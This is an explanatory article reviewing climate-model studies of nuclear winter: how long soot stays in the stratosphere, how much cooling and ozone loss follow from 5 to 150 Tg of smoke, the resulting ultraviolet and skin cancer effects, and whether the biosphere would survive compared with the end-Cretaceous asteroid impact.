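### How sunlight keeps soot aloft

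Air warmed by soot can keep rising for weeks after the fires are out, a process called self-lofting. Ordinary warm air soon stops climbing, but the Sun goes on heating soot, so sooty air can keep climbing through the stable layers of the stratosphere. A few tenths of a teragram of smoke from the August 2017 forest fires in British Columbia, only a few per cent of it soot, heated the air by about 7°C and rose from 12 kilometres to above 20 within weeks, according to Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*.

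Soot that rises higher stays in the stratosphere longer, because it takes more time to sink out or be carried out by the slow circulation towards the poles. Soot also slows this circulation by heating the stratosphere and cooling the ground, which weakens the upward motion of air in the tropics. Coupe's group simulated 150 Tg of soot and found that this upward motion fell by more than 80% for up to four years.

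Modellers describe how long soot stays in the stratosphere by its residence time, *T*, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its peak. After *t* years, the fraction left is e^(−*t*/*T*). After a decade, about a third of the soot remains if *T* is 8.7 years, but only 6% if *T* is 3.5 years. Volcanic particles, which are pale and hardly rise by themselves, have a residence time of about one year.

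The 8.7-year figure, for 5 Tg of soot, is the longest in the research. It comes from *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014). A year earlier, Andrea Stenke's group had calculated little more than half that. The most recent estimate, more than four years, comes from a conference paper, *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026). The earliest estimates from a modern model are in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007).

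| Climate model | Soot (Tg) | Residence time (years) | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelE | 5 / 50 / 150 | 6 / 5.5 / 4.6 | Robock and colleagues |
| SOCOL3 | 5 | 4 to 4.6 | Stenke's group |
| WACCM4, particles of fixed size | 5 | 8.7 | Mills and colleagues |
| WACCM4, particles that grow | 150 | 3.5 | Coupe and colleagues |
| E3SM | 5 | 2 to 3 | Wagman's group at Livermore |
| CanESM5 | 12 to 24 | 3.3 to 3.7 | Cheung and colleagues |
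| CESM2-WACCM6 | 5, 16 and others | over 4 | Zhuo and colleagues |

Two features of the models explain much of the spread. One is the height of the simulated atmosphere. WACCM4, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), extends to about 140 kilometres, and ModelE, from NASA's Goddard Institute, extends to 80. In the WACCM4 runs, soot reached the top of the stratosphere, 50 to 60 kilometres up, within a month and rose much higher than in ModelE.

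The other feature is particle size, because soot particles collide and stick together, and large ones fall faster. Mills's group kept every particle the same size, arguing that clumped soot forms loose chains and sheets that fall slowly. When Coupe's group let the particles grow in the same model, their average radius passed one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre, within two years, and the residence time was 3.5 years. The comparison is imperfect because Coupe's group used thirty times as much soot, which means many more collisions. Still, 8.7 years looks like the top of the range, and most other estimates lie between three and six.

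### Five teragrams

Mills and colleagues simulated the climate for 26 years after placing 5 Tg of soot over India and Pakistan on 1 January 2013. They ran three simulations with slightly different starting conditions, a fourth with larger soot particles, and three without the soot for comparison. Rain removed about a quarter to a third of the soot in the first four months.

The National Academies committee pooled several groups' results for 5 Tg of soot. In the second year, about 3.5 Tg remained in the air and cut sunlight at the ground by a global average of about 10 watts per square metre. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, the largest of the twentieth century by this measure, cut it by at most 4 watts, and that effect faded with a residence time of one year. The global average temperature was lowest two to four years after the war, when it had fallen by 1.4°C, plus or minus 0.2. Robock's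 *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, a web page at Rutgers University, reports that rainfall fell by 9% in his earlier simulation of the same war.

Land would cool more than the global average. The ground responds to a loss of sunlight like a layer of water about a metre deep, and the upper ocean like one nearly 70 metres deep. Land therefore cools within weeks, while the sea takes about a decade to adjust fully. In the simulations by Mills and colleagues, most of the sea surface cooled by 0.5 to 1°C, while land between 30° and 60° north cooled by 1.5 to 5°C in summer and 2 to 8°C in winter. Frost shortened growing seasons by 10 to 40 days a year for five years. The world's surface was colder on average than at any time in the past thousand years, and it stayed colder than in the comparison runs for more than 25 years.

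These numbers may slightly understate the cooling. The heated air made the model unstable, so the researchers had to shorten its time step from 30 minutes to 10, which produced too much cloud. The extra cloud reflects sunlight, leaving less for the soot to block.

### Fifty and 150 teragrams

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov simulated the ten years after 50 or 150 Tg of smoke entered the air over the United States and Russia during a week in May. The 50 Tg case had a third as much smoke as the 150 Tg case, but it reduced sunlight and rainfall about half as much and cooled the climate a little less than half as much.

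Each additional teragram of soot blocks less sunlight than the one before. According to a curve that the National Academies committee fitted to published simulations, sunlight reaching the ground falls by about 51 watts per square metre with 20 Tg of soot in the air in the second year, about 82 with 40 Tg and about 109 with 80 Tg. The ground normally receives roughly 160 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe and over day and night.

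Robock and his colleagues simulated the effect of 150 Tg of soot and found that the world cooled by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still 4°C colder after a decade. In summer, large parts of North America were more than 20°C colder than normal, and much of Eurasia was more than 30°C colder. Global rainfall fell by 45%. At the coldest point of the last ice age, some 18,000 years ago, the world was about 5°C colder than in recent times. An ice age takes thousands of years to develop, whereas the cooling from soot would begin within weeks.

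After their 2007 simulation, Robock and colleagues asked other researchers to repeat the experiment with a different climate model. Coupe and colleagues, including Robock, did so in 2019 using WACCM4. They put the same amount of soot over the same countries in the same week of May, then compared the results with those from 2007.

| 150 Tg of soot | ModelE (2007) | WACCM4 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest global cooling | about 9°C | about 9°C |
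| Greatest loss of global rainfall | 47% | 58% |
| Residence time | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Soot left after ten years | 19 Tg | less than 2 Tg |

Soot left the atmosphere sooner in WACCM4 than in ModelE, but the simulated climate was 1 to 2°C colder from the second year to the fifth. This was partly because Coupe's group, using WACCM4, assumed pure soot, while Robock's group, using ModelE in 2007, assumed a paler mixture that included dust and other smoke. The soot particles in WACCM4 also clumped together and blocked more light until they became heavy enough to fall out.

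In the WACCM4 simulation, less than 40% of normal sunlight reached the ground for three years. In the second summer, the average temperature was below freezing as far south as northern Texas. In Iowa, the daily minimum rose above freezing only once in 730 days. The growing season, measured as the longest run of frost-free days, shrank to fewer than 50 days across much of the interior of the United States and most of Eastern Europe, and to fewer than 25 in all of Russia. In China, only the southeast stayed above freezing in summer.

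Rain failed in places that stayed warm enough for crops. The summer monsoon in Asia depends on land heating faster than the sea, and in this simulation it disappeared for at least seven years. Some deserts, including parts of the Sahara, became wetter. Strong westerly winds carried Atlantic air north, so the first two winters were milder than usual in parts of Scandinavia and the Arctic.

The agreement between two quite different models is good evidence that 150 Tg of soot would bring freezing summers to the northern continents. The simulations do not show whether a war would produce that much soot, which would require deliberately burning cities on a huge scale. Both also started with the soot already spread evenly over two countries in the upper troposphere, so the modellers assumed that it had completed the hardest part of its rise.

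### Twelve to 24 teragrams

Few studies had examined soot loads between the two standard cases, although these are nearer to what a large but less extreme war might produce. Cheung and colleagues used the Canadian Earth System Model, CanESM5, to simulate 12, 16, 20 and 24 Tg of soot released over the United States and Russia in the first week of January. They ran the 20 Tg case fifteen times and the others three times each, and every run covered twenty years.

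More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within the first year, compared with less than a third in most earlier simulations of 5 or 150 Tg. Most of it never rose far above 15 kilometres. Soot below that height had a residence time of three months, compared with more than three years for soot above it.

The interiors of the northern continents then cooled by as much as 8°C in January and February. By summer, with 12 Tg, the world as a whole was warmer than normal. With 20 Tg, the summer was 3 to 5°C warmer around Tibet, 2 to 3°C warmer in western North America and 1 to 2°C warmer in northern Africa. Cooling returned by the end of the year and lasted for more than a decade, mostly at high latitudes.

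| Change in global average temperature | 12 Tg | 24 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| First January and February | −0.39°C | −0.60°C |
| First June to August | +0.36°C | −0.10°C |
| Years 6 to 15 | −0.17°C | −0.62°C |

Cheung's group traced the summer warming to soot that had stayed in the lower atmosphere. The soot warmed the air, which sent more infrared radiation to the ground. The air also became more stable, so the ground lost less heat through rising air and evaporation. The extra warmth was strongest at night, when soot blocks no sunlight, and over pale, dry land, where soot also absorbs light reflected from below. Most of these regions grow few crops, and rainfall stayed below normal throughout, so the warmth would help wildfires spread more than it would help crops.

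Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg increased the cooling in years 6 to 15 by a factor of 3.6. Thicker soot heats the air more strongly, so it rises more easily. The amount that got above 15 kilometres increased by a factor of 2.6, from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg. It also lasted a few months longer, which over ten years would leave about a third more soot in the air. Multiplied together, the two effects give a factor of about 3.5, close to the increase in cooling.

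In ModelE, by contrast, larger loads had shorter residence times, because thick soot at the top of the cloud shaded the soot below and kept it from rising. Both effects could be real, since adding soot would help a thin cloud rise but not a very thick one. The committee suggested a cooling of about 0.27°C per teragram for small loads, but the Canadian results show that it is risky to apply the same rate to 12 or 24 Tg.

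The Canadian model also cools less than the others. It was about 0.6°C colder than normal in years 6 to 15 after 24 Tg of soot, while ModelE was still more than 0.5°C colder a decade after only 5 Tg. Part of the difference may come from the season, because a January war between Russia and the United States would release its soot under a weak winter Sun. Mills and colleagues found that a war in May had much the same effect as one in January, but they put the soot over the subtropics.

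The rest may come from the way CanESM5 represents the upper air. The model stops a little below 50 kilometres and divides the stratosphere into few layers, so soot cannot climb as high as it does in WACCM4 and probably falls out too soon. The model also treats all soot as ready to take up water from the start, which exposes it to rain. But the model's soot particles do not clump together, which probably keeps the surviving soot up for too long. Nobody has measured which of these opposing effects is larger. Zhuo and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the Canadian study, used CESM2-WACCM6, which reaches much higher. In their simulations, soot rose into the mesosphere, the layer above the stratosphere, and its residence time was over four years. This suggests that the low ceiling of CanESM5 shortens the cooling.

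CanESM5 became unstable above about 40 Tg, so the group could not check it against the 150 Tg simulations. The group also left out organic carbon, as most have done. In two studies that the National Academies committee reviewed, adding 15 Tg of organic matter to 5 Tg of soot reduced sunlight in the first year by a further 20% in one model and 75% in another. Organic matter also makes particles clump and fall sooner. A realistic mixture might therefore cause more cooling than pure soot in the first year and less in later years.

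### Sea ice and the deep ocean

The sea would keep the Earth cold after the soot had gone. Cold surface water is denser, so it sinks and cools the water below. Sea ice expands and reflects sunlight that open water would absorb. In the 5 Tg simulations by Mills and colleagues, Arctic sea ice grew by 10 to 25% at its peak and stayed above normal for up to 15 years. The upper 100 metres of the ocean cooled by up to 0.6°C, and the deep ocean was still cooling after 25 years.

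With 150 Tg of soot, the sea surface would be coldest three to four years after the war, averaging about 6°C below normal, according to Nautilus' *What nuclear war means for the ocean*. The article describes simulations by Harrison, Rohr and colleagues (*A New Ocean State After Nuclear War*, 2022), who found that the cooling strengthened the Atlantic's overturning circulation, in which surface water sinks in the north and flows back at depth. As the ocean recovered, it did not retrace the path by which it had cooled. They estimated that recovery would take decades at the surface and hundreds of years at depth, and that changes to Arctic sea ice would probably last thousands of years, which they called a "Nuclear Little Ice Age".

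The National Academies committee was more cautious and saw no evidence, in simulations of up to 150 Tg of soot, of a runaway growth of ice that would keep the whole Earth cool for decades or centuries. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Arctic sea ice could stay altered while the global average temperature recovers. In Coupe's 20-year simulation, nearly all the soot had gone after 15 years, but the world was still 0.5 to 1°C colder than before the war. Most nuclear-winter simulations end after 15 to 20 years because large climate models take a lot of computing power, as Jehn pointed out in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. Simulations therefore directly support a cooling that outlasts the soot by a decade or more, but a cooling that lasts for millennia is an extrapolation.

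Past eruptions support a middle position. In the 13th century, several large eruptions within fifty years put more than 300 Tg of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Ice caps grew quickly, and in a simulation of the period the area around the North Atlantic and the Arctic stayed about 0.75°C colder for nearly a century. The simulated Atlantic circulation weakened, whereas Harrison's group found that it strengthened, so the ocean's response may depend on how the cooling happens.

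Results differ even on whether Antarctic sea ice would grow or shrink. Mills's group found 20 to 75% more at the peak. Robock lists a 2023 paper by Coupe, Harrison and others that reports a sudden reduction despite the cooling.

### A handful of models

The widely quoted results for 150 Tg come from only two comprehensive climate models, ModelE and WACCM4. The National Academies committee noted that, by 2025, every study of the ocean's circulation and deep water after a nuclear war had used NCAR's model. Robock and Toon are co-authors of the papers by Mills, Coupe and Harrison. The Los Alamos group, which disputes how much soot would rise high into the atmosphere, also used WACCM4 for the climate and found a similar residence time of about eight years for 5 Tg.

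The work on smaller soot loads is more independent. Stenke's group, the Livermore group and the Canadian team each used other models, and all found that soot in the stratosphere cools the Earth for years. The duration remains unsettled, with residence times for the same 5 Tg of soot ranging from two to three years in the Livermore model to 8.7 years in the simulations by Mills and colleagues.

Jehn proposed settling such differences with a version of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate centres run the same experiments on global warming and compare the results. For nuclear winter, each centre would simulate the release of the same mass of soot at the same height, place and date, so any difference between the results would come from the models. Climate scientists already run a comparison of this kind for volcanic eruptions, and it has included CanESM5.

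The National Academies committee recommended a second stage in which modellers would run each model many times while varying poorly known quantities, such as the share of soot in the smoke, the size of the particles and the height at which they start. The committee also wanted coordinated simulations of the ocean, especially for smaller wars.

Such a comparison could show whether the warm first summer appears in models other than CanESM5, whether 5 Tg of soot stays in the atmosphere for three years or nine, and whether the changes to the sea ice persist in other models. It would not reduce the uncertainty about the soot load, because every centre would assume the same amount.

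## Ozone loss from smoke

The soot that cools the ground also heats the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Early calculations left out this heating and counted only the nitrogen oxides from fireballs. The 1985 National Academies committee estimated a 17% loss this way for a war of 6,500 megatons. A 1990 simulation included both effects. Computers of the time could simulate only 20 days, but by then the stratosphere had warmed by more than 50°C over large regions and as much as 15% of the ozone overhead had been lost, according to the National Academies report of 2025.

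Mills, Toon and colleagues (2008), in *Massive global ozone loss predicted following regional nuclear conflict*, simulated the ten years after the India–Pakistan war with 5 Tg of soot. In the simulation, global ozone was 20 to 25% lower for five years, and substantial losses continued for another five. The 100 bombs had a total yield of 1.5 megatons, less than 1/4,000 of the yield in the 1985 committee's war.

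### How hot smoke destroys ozone

In the 2008 simulation a fifth of the soot rained out within ten days. Sunlight lifted the rest, some of it to about 80 kilometres, and the stratosphere stayed 30 to 60°C warmer than normal throughout the first year. Heat speeds up two reactions in particular:

O₃ + O → 2O₂

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

The first reaction destroys ozone directly. The second begins the cycle of nitrogen reactions that Johnston and Crutzen had worried about in aircraft exhaust. Between 20 and 30 kilometres up, where ozone is most concentrated, the warming made the first reaction three to six times as fast and the second two to four times as fast, for the same amounts of gas.

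The first reaction did the most damage in the early months, but its rate halved within a year as it used up ozone and oxygen atoms. The nitrogen cycle stayed faster than normal for about eight years. The rising smoke plume helped sustain it by carrying up nitrous oxide, the natural source of the stratosphere's nitric oxide. The slow circulation that normally removes nitrogen oxides from the stratosphere then dropped to less than half its usual speed, so they stayed longer.

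The ozone loss from fireballs depends on how high each bomb's cloud rises. Smoke heats the stratosphere, which speeds up the destruction of ozone by nitrogen oxides already there. The loss from smoke depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere and how hot it makes the air, so smaller warheads give no protection against it. Charles Bardeen's group at NCAR later added nitrogen oxides from fireballs and fires to the same kind of simulation, and the result for 5 Tg of soot hardly changed.

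Water vapour adds a little to the ozone loss. Air normally enters the stratosphere through a very cold layer that freezes out nearly all its moisture, leaving 3 to 4.5 molecules of water per million molecules of air. In simulations, soot warmed this layer, typically letting through another 4 or 5 per million. Water breaks down into hydrogen compounds that also destroy ozone in a cycle. In the 5 Tg simulation this cycle ran nearly twice as fast but destroyed less than a tenth as much ozone as either of the main reactions.

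The tropics lost only about 10% of their ozone in the first three or four years, because ultraviolet light passed through the thinned layer, split oxygen molecules lower down and made new ozone there. Mills and colleagues call this self-healing. The middle latitudes lost 25 to 45%, and the far north 50 to 70%. For up to five years, ozone outside the tropics stayed near the level that defines the Antarctic ozone hole.

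The group also simulated 1 Tg of soot. This case deserves more attention than it has had, because 5 Tg looks close to the most that 100 such bombs could send up. Global ozone fell by 8% at worst, about a third of the loss from five times as much soot, with losses near 40% at the poles. By the sixth year, global ozone was within a few per cent of normal.

### Chlorine from burning plastic

A modern city contains a lot of chlorine, most of it in PVC pipes, window frames and cables, and some bromine in flame retardants. Both destroy ozone in catalytic cycles, as nitric oxide does. The Future of Life Institute funded the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon to study how much they would add to ozone loss after a nuclear war.

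Most chlorine in the stratosphere does not destroy ozone because it is bound in compounds such as hydrogen chloride. When these compounds react on the surface of particles, they release chlorine that can destroy ozone. Over Antarctica in spring, these reactions occur on clouds of ice and acid and cause the ozone hole. Smoke would heat the stratosphere and keep such clouds from forming, and in the 2008 simulation the Antarctic hole did not form for the first two years. But Solomon's group found that hydrogen chloride dissolves unusually well in the organic carbon of old smoke, which can enable the same kind of reactions without the clouds.

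The Australian fires of 2019–20 are the best evidence that smoke can destroy ozone. They put about 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, and a 2023 study by Solomon's group attributes to it an ozone loss of 3 to 5% over the southern middle latitudes. The smoke warmed the air by less than 4°C, so heat can hardly explain the loss. Scaling up from these fires, the National Academies committee thought it plausible that 5 Tg of smoke would destroy 10 to 25% of the ozone in the middle latitudes, and more if the smoke were richer in soot and stayed up longer.

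*Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic*, a workshop talk by Yook and Solomon (2025), described simulations of the India–Pakistan war with the new chemistry. The simulated fires sent up 5 Tg of soot, 1.6 Tg of organic carbon, 3 Tg of chlorine and 0.08 Tg of bromine, as well as nitrogen oxides. Yook and Solomon simulated the soot and organic carbon alone, then added the other emissions one at a time and all together. With chlorine and bromine, ozone losses were much larger over the middle latitudes and the poles, and global ozone fell by about 40% within a year. In the full study, published that December, the loss exceeded 80% over the Arctic and reached about 50% over the northern middle latitudes.

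The 3 Tg of chlorine is a high estimate. It comes from multiplying 250 Tg of burning fuel by measured emissions, such as 11 grams of hydrogen chloride per kilogram of burning building, which gives 3.25 Tg of chlorine. The calculation then puts nearly all of this in the upper troposphere with the soot. But hydrogen chloride dissolves readily in water, and a firestorm's plume needs condensing water to climb that high, so rain would probably remove a good part of the hydrogen chloride on the way. The amount of fuel is also the high estimate that gives 5 Tg of soot. If the cities held less fuel, the fires would produce less soot and less chlorine.

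### Estimates for the same war

Five simulations of the India–Pakistan war with 5 Tg of soot give these results:

| Study | Model | What the fires sent up | Greatest global ozone loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues, 2008 | WACCM3 | Soot | 20–25% |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | WACCM4 | Soot | 20–25% |
| Bardeen's group, 2021 | WACCM4 | Soot, nitrogen oxides | about 25% |
| Yook and Solomon, 2025 | WACCM4 | Soot, organic carbon, nitrogen oxides, chlorine, bromine | about 40% |
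| Zhuo and colleagues, 2026 | CESM2-WACCM6 | Soot | about 12% |

The first three agree closely, though they treat the soot differently. Bardeen's group modelled particles that clump and fall, and ozone recovered in about 12 years, sooner than in the 2014 simulation, where the soot stayed up longer. So particle size affects how long the loss lasts far more than how severe it is. The group also modelled how smoke blocks the sunlight that drives chemical reactions below it, which made little difference at 5 Tg.

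Yook and Solomon's higher figure comes mainly from chlorine and bromine. But the new chemistry also reduced one source of loss. In their runs, reactions on the smoke particles removed nitrogen oxides, so the nitrogen cycle destroyed less ozone than normal. That cycle was the main and most lasting cause of loss in the older simulations.

The low estimate is harder to explain. Zhuo and colleagues used a newer model from the same family and still got more than 50°C of warming, so weak heating is an unlikely explanation. Leaving out chlorine and bromine does not explain it either, because the studies that found twice the loss also left them out. Organic matter increased the loss in their simulations too. They also found that 5 Tg of soot from India and Pakistan destroyed about as much ozone as 16 Tg from the United States and Russia, so scaling the estimate for one war by the amount of soot does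 not give a reliable estimate for another.

All five studies used models from NCAR, so the agreement among the first three is weaker evidence than it appears. Stenke's group used a different model, and its losses were broadly similar once the committee allowed for the smaller amount of smoke that reached the stratosphere. For 5 Tg of smoke, a global loss between 10 and 40% seems defensible, though the upper end would require chlorine to reach the stratosphere without being washed out by rain.

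### Darkness first, then ultraviolet light

The ultraviolet index measures how strongly sunlight burns skin. The World Health Organization advises people to protect themselves when the index reaches 3 and to avoid the midday sun when it reaches 8, and it calls anything above 11 extreme. In the 2014 simulations by Mills and colleagues, the 5 Tg war raised the summer index by 30 to 80% over the middle latitudes. In June the index peaked at 12 to 21 over the most populous parts of North America and southern Europe.

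With 150 Tg of soot, Bardeen's group found that the world would lose 75% of its ozone at the worst point, and the tropics 65%. The cause is partly different because so much smoke blocks the short-wave light that makes ozone, and production drops steeply. Far more water also enters the stratosphere, and the hydrogen compounds it forms become a leading cause of loss. Nitrogen oxides from fireballs and fires add only about 5% for the first few years.

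Yet at first the ground would receive less ultraviolet light than normal, because soot absorbs it as well. Light has to get through both layers, so their effects multiply:

UV = UV₀ · exp(−τ_soot) · exp(−τ_ozone)

Here UV₀ is the ultraviolet light arriving from above and each τ is an optical depth. At a wavelength where the normal ozone layer has an optical depth of 2, 14% of the light gets through. Losing 75% of the ozone cuts that depth to 0.5. If the soot has an optical depth of 3, only 3% gets through, about a fifth of the normal amount. When the soot has thinned to 1.5, it absorbs as much as the missing ozone did, and the amount getting through is normal. Once it has thinned to 0.3, 45% gets through, more than three times the normal amount. Soot falls out faster than ozone recovers, so darkness always comes before the increase in ultraviolet light. With 5 Tg of soot, the layer is too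 thin to make up for the lost ozone, and ultraviolet light rises almost at once.

Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, reanalysed the simulations by Bardeen's and Yook's groups for changes in UV-B, the part of sunlight that does most to burn skin and that ozone mostly absorbs. With 150 Tg of soot, UV-B dropped by about 90% within six months and did not exceed its normal level until about the seventh year. By years eight and nine it was about 40% above normal. The National Academies committee estimated a rise of 10 to 20% from the same simulation, so one of the two figures is probably wrong by a factor of two or more.

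The index would then pass 35 in the tropics and 45 in the southern polar summer. The model gives clear-sky values above 20 in the tropics without a war, so the tropical figure is less than double the normal one. Bardeen's group also calculated that, during the early darkness, too little UV-B would reach the ground for about four years. Skin needs UV-B to make vitamin D, so children would be at risk of rickets.

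### What the extra ultraviolet light would do to people

Xu and colleagues also worked out how many people would die of skin cancer. Their starting point is a rule from studies of the ozone layer, in which the death rate rises in proportion to the dose of ultraviolet light:

ΔI / I = *C* × ΔUV / UV₀

*I* is the normal death rate, UV₀ the normal dose, and *C* the percentage by which deaths rise for each 1% increase in dose. They applied the formula to the three main skin cancers, by country, age and sex, and reduced the effect for darker skin, by a factor of 26 for the darkest. Cancer can appear decades after exposure, so they continued the count for a century.

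| Change in skin cancer deaths | 5 Tg, Bardeen's simulation | 5 Tg, Yook's simulation with chlorine | 150 Tg, Bardeen's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of the simulation | 5,300 more (15 years) | 9,800 more (10 years) | 8,500 fewer (15 years) |
| After a century | 21,200 more | 75,000 more | 15,800 fewer |

Russia would have the most extra deaths from the regional war, because its people are mostly light-skinned and live far north, where ozone loss is greatest. The United States and China would also have many. After the 150 Tg war, six years of dim light would prevent more cancers than the excess ultraviolet would later cause, even over a century.

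These totals depend on strong assumptions. Xu's group kept the world's population constant at its 2000 level, with nobody killed by the bombs or by hunger. It assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before and use no more clothing or sunscreen, and that ultraviolet light would return to normal as soon as each simulation ended. The group also inferred skin colour from local sunlight, which gave people in much of central and eastern Asia the same skin colour as northern Europeans. When it treated everyone as white, the totals for the regional war changed by less than a factor of two.

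Some of these choices make the totals too high and others too low. There are two billion more people now than in 2000, and hunger weakens the immune system, which raises the risk of skin cancer, but people who knew about the danger would cover up. Allowing for famine hardly changes the count for the 5 Tg war, but so few people would be left after the 150 Tg war that the largest number of deaths avoided falls from 17,000 to about 1,100.

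Part of the gap between 5,300 and 9,800 deaths comes from the two models' different UV-B levels without a war. UV-B peaks at about 0.68 watts per square metre in both 5 Tg simulations, but Yook's model starts from a lower level than Bardeen's, so the same peak is an increase of up to 55% in Yook's and about 20% in Bardeen's.

Xu and colleagues describe the 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century as comparable to the normal toll of about 72,000 a year. But the normal toll over a century would be about 7 million, so the extra deaths would add roughly 1%. They also cite an earlier estimate that the explosions in the same kind of war would directly kill more than 21 million people. The Future of Life Institute funded this study too, so a sponsor's wish to reassure can't explain the small numbers.

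Losing 40% of the world's ozone, or 80% of the Arctic's, is not by itself evidence of a threat to the human species. In the worst years, people with medium skin would burn in under 15 minutes across most of the world, and fair-skinned people in about 10. That would be miserable and make farm work harder. But clothing, shade and working at dusk all reduce exposure to ultraviolet light, and skin cancer mostly kills people long after they have had children. Even if Xu's largest figure were a hundred times too low, the extra deaths over a century would be less than 0.1% of the people now alive. The 150 Tg war has by far the greatest ozone loss but the fewest skin cancer deaths.

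The count covers only deaths from skin cancer. It omits eye damage, although the ultraviolet light that causes cataracts would rise by up to 19% even after the 5 Tg war in Bardeen's simulation. It also omits harm to crops and wild species, which cannot cover up or move indoors.

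## Whether the biosphere would survive

The claim that nuclear war would destroy the biosphere can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. Strictly, it means that all life on Earth would end. It can also mean a mass extinction, or only that forests, lakes and seas would suffer badly for years or decades before recovering, perhaps with fewer species.

### Why a war could not end all life

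Much of life on Earth does not depend on the weather at the surface. Microbes live in rock several kilometres underground and in mud far below the sea floor, where the cold, darkness and ultraviolet light after a war would not affect them. Around hot springs on the floor of the deep ocean, bacteria get their energy from chemicals in the water and feed communities of animals. Most of these animals need oxygen that plants and plankton made at the surface, but many of the microbes do not. Even at the surface, some bacteria survive about a thousand times the radiation dose that kills a person, and many others form spores that can lie dormant for years.

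The survivors would not run out of oxygen. Burning every plant on Earth and all the organic matter in the soil would use less than 1% of the oxygen in the air.

Killing the deepest microbes would require heating the planet itself. As a rough guide, boiling away the oceans would take about 900 billion megatons, nearly 70 million times the total of about 13,000 megatons that Sagan counted in the American and Soviet arsenals of 1983.

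Life has also recovered from much worse than a nuclear war. Kaiho (2022) estimates in *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* that the greatest known extinction, about 252 million years ago, killed 80% of marine species and 97% of land species. Handler's answer that the biosphere would survive is well supported if he meant that some life would.

### The 1983 forecast

Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 others, including several of the best-known biologists of the time, made the main scientific case for a mass extinction in a 1983 paper. They assumed a 10,000-megaton exchange, the most severe war the TTAPS group had modelled. According to *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter?*, an editorial in the conservation journal *Oryx*, such a war would cut light to about 1% of normal or less and cool the middle of continents to as low as −40°C, and both light and temperature would take at least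 a year to recover.

The biologists predicted that about 30% of the land in the northern middle latitudes would receive a radiation dose that would kill most adults. Over the following weeks it would become too dark for photosynthesis, and animals that did not freeze would starve. Thick ice would cover lakes and rivers. In the sea, the darkness would stop the growth of phytoplankton, the microscopic drifting organisms that feed almost everything else there. Once the smoke and dust had cleared, ultraviolet light would injure the surviving organisms.

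The number of extinctions would depend mostly on what happened in the tropics. Sagan pointed out that two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator, where temperatures hardly change with the seasons, so most of them have never had to survive a frost. Tropical species also fared worse than others in earlier mass extinctions. If the cold reached the tropics, it could wipe out species that live only in a single valley or on one mountain.

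The group also worried about combinations of stresses. Radiation kills birds more easily than insects, for example, so plant-eating insects might multiply just as cold and darkness had weakened the plants. No one had ever exposed even an aquarium to all of these conditions at once. Such combinations could well increase the damage, but nobody could say by how much.

Later work cast more doubt on the assumed cold and fallout than on the biological reasoning. Three-dimensional climate models predicted temperatures well above −40°C, and SCOPE expected lethal fallout over a smaller share of the land. Its biologists concluded that global fallout would do little harm to ecosystems compared with the other effects of nuclear war.

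### "Seems possible" and "likely"

In the abstract of *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, Ehrlich and his co-authors wrote that it "seems possible" that a large share of the world's species, from animals to microbes, would die out. They went further in the conclusion, writing that almost any realistic war between the superpowers would be likely to change the environment enough to cause an extinction at least as bad as the one that killed the dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous.

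Sagan quoted the passage at length in *Foreign Affairs*. *The Long-term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Myers 1984), a commentary by one of the co-authors, quoted it as the paper's summation. The comparison with the dinosaurs therefore came from the scientists themselves, not from journalists. Sagan was vaguer about extinctions when he wrote for the general public. His article in *Parade* said that many species would die out and that the ties between living things would be torn, "perhaps irreparably", but did not mention the Cretaceous. The *Oryx* editorial went further on one point, reporting that more than 100 scientists had agreed unanimously that a large war would permanently damage the world's ecosystems.

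The paper's conclusion has a gap in its logic, because it applies a result for the worst war to almost any war. That step made sense if the TTAPS group was right about the 100-megaton threshold, which would put nearly every war between the superpowers close to the worst case. Later models did away with the threshold and so removed the support for this inference.

### The asteroid

An asteroid hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago, and about 75% of known species died out. The table compares this impact with the two standard cases in nuclear winter research. The asteroid figures are common estimates, and some are very uncertain.

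| | Asteroid | War with 150 Tg of soot | War with 5 Tg of soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (megatons) | about 100 million | 440 | 1.5 |
| Soot (Tg) | several hundred to tens of thousands | 150 | 5 |
| Greatest global cooling | 15 to more than 25°C | about 9°C | about 1.4°C |
| Light for plants, global average | almost none for months, perhaps up to two years | about 40% of normal in the first year | more than 90% of normal |

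The asteroid released about 230,000 times as much energy as the 4,400 warheads in the 150 Tg case. Energy is a poor guide to the danger, because the main threat to species in both cases comes from smoke, dust and other particles in the high atmosphere, which do damage far from the explosions. A warhead aimed at a city produces a lot of smoke for its energy. The asteroid produced between a few and a few hundred times as much soot as the 150 Tg war would. It also threw up hundreds of billions of tons of sulphur compounds and rock dust, which blocked sunlight.

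Nuclear war comes closest to the asteroid impact in its cooling, which would be about a third to a half as large. A 9°C fall within a few years would be a huge shock to living things, and the difference in cooling alone is too small to rule out a mass extinction.

The amount of light that would remain is a better reason to doubt it. In most reconstructions of the impact, photosynthesis nearly stopped across the world, so the food supply failed at its base on land and in the sea at once. For the 150 Tg war, the National Academies committee cited a simulation in which the global average of light that plants can use fell from 62 to 25 watts per square metre and took about ten years to recover. Many plants can grow in that much light if they are warm enough. Northern lands would be much darker than the average in the first weeks, and cold would stop growth in many places that had enough light,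 but a worldwide halt like the one forecast in 1983 would be unlikely.

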